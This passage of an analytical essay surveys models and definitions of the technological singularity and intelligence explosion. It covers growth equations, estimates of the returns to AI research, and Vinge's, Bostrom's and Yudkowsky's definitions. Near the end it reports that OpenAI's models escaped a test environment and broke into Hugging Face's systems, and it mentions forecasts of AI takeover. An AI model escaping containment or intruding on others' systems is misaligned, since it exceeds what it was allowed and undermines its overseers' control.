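With $p = 0.5$, each doubling of $A$ takes about 41% longer than the one before. With $p = 1$, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With $p = 1.5$, the first doubling takes 5.9 years and each later one takes about 29% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 20 years, so this is the only one of the three cases with a finite-time singularity.

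A value of $p$ slightly above 1 also produces a singularity, but much later. With $p = 1.1$, it comes after 100 years. After 20 years, $A$ is 9.3, compared with 7.4 for exponential growth and 6.2 for $p = 0.9$, which never produces a singularity. These curves would be hard to tell apart with only 20 years of noisy data.

The equation stops describing the world near the divergence. With $p = 1.5$, $A$ would have to grow from 6,400 to infinity in the last three months. Training one leading AI model takes about that long, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Ord doubts that anyone working on these growth models believes $A$ will become infinite. They claim that the equation could fit a long stretch of growth before other factors take over.

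Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a well-known 1960 model that fitted a curve of this kind to past population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. The actual population is now a little over 8 billion.

Ord's own contribution is to account for the fact that AI systems improve in generations, each of which takes time. Suppose that every generation takes a year and squares the ability of the last, so that $A$ goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is far faster than exponential growth, yet $A$ is finite at every date, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. A singularity requires generations to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. If the first doubling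 of speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains in ability add up to infinity. Training runs and experiments surely have some minimum length, so a true singularity looks impossible in practice. Growth could still be extremely fast, and for most purposes it would hardly matter whether the curve actually had a vertical asymptote or only appeared to.

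### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument explicit premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
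3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", since a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest could stop the process.

He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because parents can produce a human-level intelligence without knowing how to produce a greater one. Training neural networks has been extendible so far, since larger networks trained on more data have usually been more capable. If the method that produces AI is extendible, people will soon extend it and get AI+.

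The third premise relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd generation is more than 1,000 times as intelligent as the first system. The thesis supplies the kind of premise Good's argument lacked, because it rules out percentage gains that shrink from one system to the next. But it leaves the timing open. If each generation took a year, 73 generations would take most of a century.

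Chalmers defended the thesis briefly, observing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but that Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also switches from intelligence to design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was yet unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the third premise with little support. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold all the way to AI++, though not forever.

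### Do improvements get harder too quickly?

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson imagined an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard and the first round takes a year, each later round is about 1% shorter than the one before, and the engineer becomes infinitely smart after 101 years. But people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the task may get harder faster than the engineer gets smarter. Hanson noted that computers had made chip engineers much more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the engineers' design problems had also become harder.

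Thorstad develops this into the most important of his five objections. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research.

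His example from computing supports his case less than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell 18-fold, so companies had to increase their research effort about 18-fold to keep Moore's law going. That is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. Davidson and colleagues give a similar figure for computing power per dollar.

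Research can get much harder and still have very high returns. If chips could have done the work of chip researchers, each doubling of research effort would have led to several more doublings. Economic growth models of AI already include the increasing difficulty that Thorstad describes. The unresolved question is whether the supply of researchers grows faster than that difficulty.

Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that an intelligent system will look for ways round an obstacle, unlike a pile of uranium, which does not try to push out the rod absorbing its neutrons. But there may be no way round a drug trial or training run that takes a month.

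Thorstad is surely right that physical limits would eventually stop the growth, but how far away they are is disputed. He cites transistors only about ten atoms wide. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements alone could still be equivalent to having about 10 trillion times as much computing power, though an estimate that large is bound to be very rough. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, and say that nobody knows where it will start to flatten.

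He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Every 400 points in chess ratings multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. A model of AI research can also count how many AI researchers of a fixed quality a given set of chips can run, instead of measuring intelligence.

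Thorstad's remaining objection is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He is right that the claim he attacks needs it, since that claim is that accelerating growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Researchers have since tried to test a less extraordinary claim, that AI progress could speed up for a few years without more computing power or staff.

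### The conditions for acceleration

Most of the tests start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

For AI, $A$ is usually the efficiency of the software. $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so twice as many researchers may make less than twice the progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls over time.

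Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $L = CA$, where $C$ is the computing power. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

This is the earlier growth equation with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is above 1 when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Economists call the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling, and progress accelerates.

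Explosive growth doesn't have to accelerate suddenly. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 1.2 and $p$ is 1.1. Even if software efficiency were tripling every year at the start, the equation's solution would take about nine years to diverge. Ord adds that this kind of model describes a "labour explosion", because it predicts more AI researchers rather than more intelligent ones.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, returns to the idea of a chain reaction and defines a reproduction number for AI progress:

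$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 10%, but half of this is lost before it reaches the next system, leaving 5%. The reproduction number is 1.25 if the next gain is 4% harder, so the effects grow from one cycle to the next, but 0.83 if it is 6% harder, so they die away. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, so apart from the delay between cycles, a reproduction number above 1 means the same as $p$ above 1.

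Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because in Burtsev's basic model both the gains and the difficulties then arrive sooner. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that the process is self-amplifying. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most about 56% a year, however large the research effort.

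In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives after 74 years instead of 96. In another, strong feedback shortens the step from human-level AI to superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months, then dies out as the remaining improvements get harder. He chose the inputs to illustrate possibilities, so the results aren't forecasts, but they show that feedback can speed up progress substantially without being explosive, and that an explosion can be temporary.

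Whether self-improvement crosses the threshold also depends on whose improvements count, which is the earlier question about the boundary of the "self". Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, and each company's gains also add 0.4 to the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1.

### Estimates of the returns

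Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate of the returns to software research with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several fields | none given | 1–4 |
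| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The estimates also come from limited stretches of past progress, so Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies to them. Even if returns were above 1 in the past, they may not stay there after another thousandfold improvement.

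Tadepalli thinks a single number is not enough, because in the older models enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much of this work AI does per unit of computing power). An explosion needs fast enough progress in both. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to humans would limit the pace of research. The same chips would have to cover more work if AI took on new tasks without becoming more efficient.

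How much the human tasks limit research depends on how far extra work on other tasks can make up for them. Suppose that people still have to do a tenth of the research. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone, however many AIs take part. If tasks can substitute for each other as much as Tadepalli assumes, the limit is roughly 370 times.

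Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. The efficiency figure is the growth of efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) divided by the growth of staff at AI companies (0.86). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

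Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a more sceptical conclusion by a different method. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three factors is above 1. The first is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 if capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research over about 15% more productive.

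They found almost no direct evidence about this. As a rough check, they used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025, that is about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure too high and conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the effect per point seems to be rising.

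The conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity. One of the estimates they list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. The same survey could therefore support either answer, depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

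All these estimates come from a period when AI companies added both researchers and chips every year. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow very quickly while the number of chips stayed the same. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers with only enough chips for a thousand researchers' experiments might not achieve much more than the thousand would.

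Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is how easily one can replace the other. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, companies that could easily substitute it for labour should have shifted strongly towards it. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from accelerating, unless ideas become easier to find as the software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

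Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that chips are not a serious bottleneck. They then considered that experiments may have to be nearly as large as the leading models. If a company has ten times as many chips but its models have also become ten times as expensive to train, it can't run more experiments of this size than before. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

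The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research each year. They assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two sources may define training differently, and an error in the ratio would not affect the results if it were constant. But when estimates for a single year disagree this much, there is little reason to believe that the ratio stayed the same for a decade.

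Whether self-improvement becomes explosive depends a good deal on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on the same chips.

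Tadepalli's 49% doesn't account for this problem. He says his model covers the computing power that AI researchers run on but leaves out what they need for experiments and training. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the figure for an explosion driven by software alone should be much lower.

### Software, chips and factories

A shortage of chips would not rule out every kind of explosion, because AI could also help make more chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explosion by what AI has to automate. For each, they estimate the probability that progress would accelerate once AI has automated the relevant work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

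| Explosion | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, data and training methods | about three months to train a model | about 50% | 10<sup>13</sup> times |
| AI-technology | also the design of chips | many months to produce the new chips in quantity | about 75% | a further 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Full-stack | also the building of chips and factories | years to build a factory | about 90% | a further 10<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>14</sup> using all the Sun's energy |

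The software explosion is the least likely of these to keep accelerating, but it could be the fastest, because a company can put better AI systems to work on research almost immediately, while expanding hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on it for this reason. The main limits on a software explosion are the fixed supply of chips for experiments, the time training takes, any research tasks that still need people, and how efficient algorithms can ultimately become.

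An AI-technology explosion would ease the shortage of computing power, because existing factories would produce better chips. Progress would still depend on how quickly those factories adopted each design, and it would be constrained by the physical limits on transistors that Thorstad describes. The evidence for acceleration is better than for a software explosion, since the historical returns to hardware research are about 5. Davidson and colleagues expect the returns to thinking alone to be lower, because chip research also needs equipment and materials.

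In a full-stack explosion, robots would build the factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time, so growth would be exponential even without new ideas, and small improvements in the robots would make the growth rate itself rise. Raw materials, energy, land and politics would then limit growth. Politics already limits this kind of construction when humans do it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

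These categories also show why "explosive" needs a definition. Davidson and colleagues would count a case where AI makes progress ten times as fast and the pace then stays constant, if that pace is fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A full-stack explosion that accelerated gently over 30 years could satisfy a definition that requires acceleration, yet seem less explosive to the people living through it than a sudden tenfold jump in the pace of progress.

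### What would have to be measured

The most direct test would be for a company to keep its staff and computing power constant for several generations of models and see whether each comparable improvement arrived sooner than the last. No leading company is likely to do this while its competitors keep growing, so researchers have to estimate how much progress came from extra people and chips and subtract it. That requires data the companies mostly don't publish.

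The most valuable of these is probably the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, while knowing all his other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

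Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the dispute about chips by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the extra labour. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone added nearly as much progress as doubling both, a software explosion would look much more plausible. If it added almost no progress, an explosion would require more or better chips.

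Neither result would measure how much a more capable model adds to research. A company could test this by randomly assigning an older or a newer model to similar research projects and comparing what the teams achieve. Calculating Burtsev's reproduction number also requires the fraction of AI-generated improvements that reach the next model, the length of the development cycle, how quickly improvements get harder to make, and how much companies gain from one another's discoveries. Without these measurements, researchers could not tell whether a steep rise in benchmark scores came from self-amplifying research or from a much larger supply of chips.

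Companies would have to repeat the measurements with each generation of AI, because the results can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its development that are easiest to improve and then has to wait for the rest to catch up. For example, if the code that runs a model uses half of a chip's capacity, AI might double the code's speed within weeks, but nothing could double it again on the same chip.

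## What "singularity" has been taken to mean

Even if AI companies made all these measurements and found that AI research had begun to amplify itself, whether a singularity had started would depend on what the word means. Its present use comes mostly from Vinge, who used it to make several claims at once.

### Vinge's definition

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. He expected this within thirty years of 1993, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The passage that leads up to this definition makes at least four claims:

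- Technology produces minds more intelligent than people.
- These minds speed up progress, partly by creating still more intelligent minds in less and less time.
- People lose control of the process.
- People's ways of understanding the world stop working.

Vinge did not say which of these define the singularity and which follow from it. He called superhuman intelligence its "essence", but later in the same essay he said the essence was "the intellectual runaway". One can happen without the other. His possible routes to superhuman intelligence included biology, AI, computer networks and close links between people and computers. A drug that made people more intelligent than anyone before them would fit his first description, but it would fit the second only if those people could use their intelligence to make better drugs, and so on.

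The boundary of "superhuman" is also vague. Vinge thought that in 1993 somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Popular Science similarly remarks that the powers of an ordinary smartphone user would awe a time traveller from that year. Vinge meant more than this. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. But he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

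Speed is not essential either. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay with later comments, contrasted a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours with a "soft takeoff" of decades or perhaps more than a century. Both lead to a singularity in his sense. But he kept his original statement that the singularity would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, which is hard to believe of a takeoff that lasts more than a century.

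He was more definite about what would happen if there were no singularity. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and the powerful machines that existed would never "wake up". In the later comments he added a possibility he considered stronger, that software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware's. A millionfold improvement in hardware would then add only six times as much to software's effectiveness as a tenfold improvement.

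### Bostrom's three components

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Bostrom complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, used "singularity" for different things. He separated three of them:

- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which nobody can know in advance what the world will be like.

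Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three but could not tell whether Vinge's definition included all three. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that no singularity had happened or that one had happened and Vinge had been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

The answer makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose someone gives each component a 50% chance, independently of the others. The chance of a singularity is then 12.5% if it requires all three, 50% if it only requires superintelligence, and 87.5% if any one of them is enough. (The components are surely not independent, but the three answers would differ in any realistic case too.)

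Bostrom's examples suggest that he took a singularity to require both superintelligence and speed. If people developed advanced nanotechnology without superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complex machines would still take years. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still bring a singularity, since important features of the world could change radically in a very short time. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition.

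### Yudkowsky's three schools

In the 2007 post for MIRI that compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, Yudkowsky divided discussions of the singularity into three schools. Each has a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one:

| School and main advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. |
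| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds more intelligent than people will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict anything about the future after such minds exist. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process soon produces superintelligence. |

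Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose, for example, that superhuman AI arrives well before 2099 and someone wants to know how much computing power a dollar will buy that year.

1. On the strong version of accelerating change, they can extend today's curve to 2099 and read off the answer.
2. On the strong version of the event horizon, they can't, because the answer depends on what superhuman minds do.
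3. On the strong version of the intelligence explosion, the old curve gives an answer that is far too low. If human engineers need two years to double the performance of chips, engineers who think a thousand times as fast would need about 18 hours, provided that thinking is the only delay.
4. The second and third claims also conflict. Anyone who says that superhuman minds will keep improving until they reach superintelligence has predicted what those minds will do. If nothing about them is predictable, they might just as well stop.

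Yudkowsky explained only how the strong claim of accelerating change conflicts with the other two. For all three to be incompatible with one another, those two must also conflict.

Yudkowsky classed Vinge under the event horizon school, which he considered the original meaning of the term, but Vinge's essay contains something from each school. It gets its dates by extending a trend in hardware, borrows the idea of a runaway increase in intelligence from I. J. Good, and concludes that human models will fail once superhuman intelligence arrives. Vinge's use of the hardware trend is consistent with that conclusion because he extends it only up to that point. His prediction of a runaway conflicts with it, because the runaway would come afterward.

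Kurzweil means something else by "singularity". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, and on an exponential curve each doubling is like the one before. The date therefore marks an amount of change that Kurzweil found impressive rather than a special point on the curve. He acknowledged this in his 2005 book, writing that the break would look sudden although growth would remain finite and continuous.

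Fortune (2026) described Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That is closer to Vinge's idea, and it's a good example of what Yudkowsky called "Singularity paste", the mixing of different schools of thought about the singularity.

An older definition made the singularity the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. On an S-shaped curve this is the midpoint, so every technology that follows such a curve would have its own singularity, and people could identify it with confidence only afterwards. Yudkowsky objected that this definition comes with no argument. It picks out a date but gives no reason to think the date matters.

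### Four cases

The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) describes a widespread belief among AI researchers and entrepreneurs that AI will bring about a singularity as it gets better at improving itself. Whether such AI would do this depends on what "singularity" means.

Suppose an AI redesigns itself every month and doubles its ability each time, so that after a year it is 4,096 times as able. Its makers know its goals and correctly predict the main things it will do. This is an intelligence explosion, and it has the features Bostrom calls Verticality and Superintelligence, but it is not an event horizon, because the makers' models still work.

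Now suppose that an AI improves itself slowly, becoming 3% more able each year, with each gain helping to produce the next. After a century it is about 19 times as able and has reorganised the economy in ways that nobody could have predicted at the start. This could be one of Vinge's soft takeoffs, but there is no explosion. It is also unclear how much of the unpredictability comes from the AI, because most forecasts would fail over a century of ordinary history. Showing that AI had made the future less predictable would require evidence that forecasts had started to fail sooner than they used to.

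Superintelligence can also arrive without recursion. Human engineers might spend forty years building a system far more intelligent than any person, and governments might then forbid its use for AI research. This scenario would have one of Vinge's two essences, superhuman intelligence, but not the other, the runaway.

In the last case, computing power doubles every two years for a century, so it grows 1,024-fold in any twenty-year period. On an ordinary graph the latest years always look steep and the earlier ones flat, so people at any date could believe they had just reached the bend in the curve. This is accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense, and it doesn't require recursive self-improvement, because an industry could achieve it by steadily adding researchers and factories.

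Recursive self-improvement therefore directly supports only the intelligence explosion, and only if the returns to research are high enough. It might lead to an event horizon, but showing that requires a further argument about what people can predict. Accelerating change and superintelligence are both possible without recursive self-improvement.

### An argument for dropping the word

In the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, the philosopher Melvin Chen argued in 2023 that nobody had yet given a precise definition of the technological singularity that everyone could accept. Existing definitions, he complained, explain it through ideas that are just as obscure, such as an intelligence explosion or superhumanity. He then offered a trilemma:

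- If "singularity" is literal, it means that some quantity becomes infinite or undefined. This happens in equations but probably never in nature. A simple formula for water going down a drain gives it infinite speed at the centre, which only shows that the formula fails there.
- If it is a metaphor for radical change through exponential growth, the evidence doesn't establish it, because the same data also fit an S-shaped curve that levels off.
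- If it is neither, it is nonsense, and so are claims that a singularity is coming.

Chen concluded that people should give up the concept. His first point is sound, and Chalmers and Ord both accept that a literal infinity is out of reach. His second point is weaker, because a radical change in human life doesn't require growth that never ends. Suppose one curve grows exponentially from 1 and another starts the same way but levels off at a million. When the first reaches 1,000, the second is at 999. Chen is right that nobody could tell them apart from the data at that stage, but both have already grown about a thousandfold.

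The trilemma also leaves out the most ordinary possibility, that an author gives an existing word a new technical meaning. Chen considered something similar when he discussed Hanson, who uses "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the Industrial Revolution. Chen compared this to Humpty Dumpty telling Alice that a word meant whatever he chose. But Hanson explained his usage, while Humpty Dumpty's listeners had no way to know what he meant. The trouble with "singularity" is that many authors have explained what they mean by it in different ways.

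To satisfy Chen, a definition would have to avoid infinite quantities and obscure terms, and allow some observation to count against the claim that a singularity is coming. For example, one could define a singularity as beginning in the first year when AI research progresses ten times as fast as in 2025 without any more chips or people. This could be tested, given an agreed measure of progress, but few people would say it is what they mean by "singularity".

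Later work has precisely defined some parts of the idea, such as Ord's condition for a finite-time singularity, Sunehag's recursive gain and Burtsev's reproduction number. None of these defines the upheaval in human affairs that Ulam and Vinge had in mind, and researchers still disagree even about what counts as an "intelligence explosion".

Some forecasters date particular events instead of defining a singularity. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports forecasts for several such events. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. People can check these forecasts without deciding whether either event would be a singularity.

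### Has it begun?

On a podcast in July 2026, Altman said that "we are now in the singularity". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about this moment at lunch without taking it very seriously. He also said AI had followed an exponential curve, with no single moment he could call the tipping point.

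News organisations defined the singularity differently when they reported Sam Altman's claim that it had arrived. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defined it as the threshold beyond which people can't predict how the technology will advance. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. By Zahn's definition, the singularity had arguably arrived by 2025, when the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code and scored better. The scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, complained that none of the executives making such claims had defined their terms.

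Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied two days after Altman's remark, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Russell didn't believe AI had reached the threshold and didn't think Altman believed it either. Russell cited Altman's recent statement that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

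This is a good argument if a singularity means that AI has taken over AI research. But Altman seems to mean something looser. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he had already written that humanity was "past the event horizon". Yet he described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he said was not the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously. Fortune interprets him as thinking that the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Someone who uses the word this way can sincerely say both that the singularity has begun and that AI will not do much of the research until 2028.

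Altman is right if "singularity" means accelerating change, but in that sense his claim is not very informative. If being on an exponential curve is enough, he could have said the same ten years earlier.

If "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, Russell has the better case. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, although that conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Altman's date for automated research doesn't settle the question by itself, because AI could in principle make progress self-amplifying while people still do much of the work.

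Russell also has the better case if the singularity requires superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds people's in nearly all domains. AI has done things that people had failed to do. Anthropic's Fable 5 model, for instance, helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. But Bostrom pointed out that current systems lack continual learning, and compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

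Altman's phrase "event horizon" suggests Vinge's sense, but he can't have meant the strong claim that the future is unpredictable, because in the same essay he predicted that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, likewise titled a lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and in it told economists and bankers to expect significant, rapid change. Kahn (2025) discussed the Darwin Gödel Machine and concluded that Altman might be right about the event horizon. A program that improves its own code is some evidence of self-improvement, but it isn't evidence that forecasting has become impossible.

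Others judged whether a singularity had begun by whether people had lost control of AI. Shortly before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman, arguing that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group answered that losing control was only part of a singularity, and that AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

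Bostrom's comparison with a black hole suggests another meaning, a point of no return. Someone who crosses a black hole's event horizon can never get back, but notices no change at the moment of crossing. If the singularity is like this, Altman could be right without being able to know it, and Russell couldn't prove him wrong by pointing out that people still do most of the research.

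## The objection that the singularity names our ignorance

If a singularity could begin without anyone being able to tell, it is hard to say what the word refers to, especially if it is defined as the point after which nobody can foresee events. Since the 1990s, critics have complained that this definition makes a gap in people's knowledge sound like a future event. That would be reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing in the world.

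Several critics supplied parts of this argument:

1. Vinge held that events beyond a certain point are unknowable to people. He wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".
2. Whether people can know about an event depends on them as well as on the event. Nobody knows next June's wheat price today, but that doesn't make it a special kind of price.
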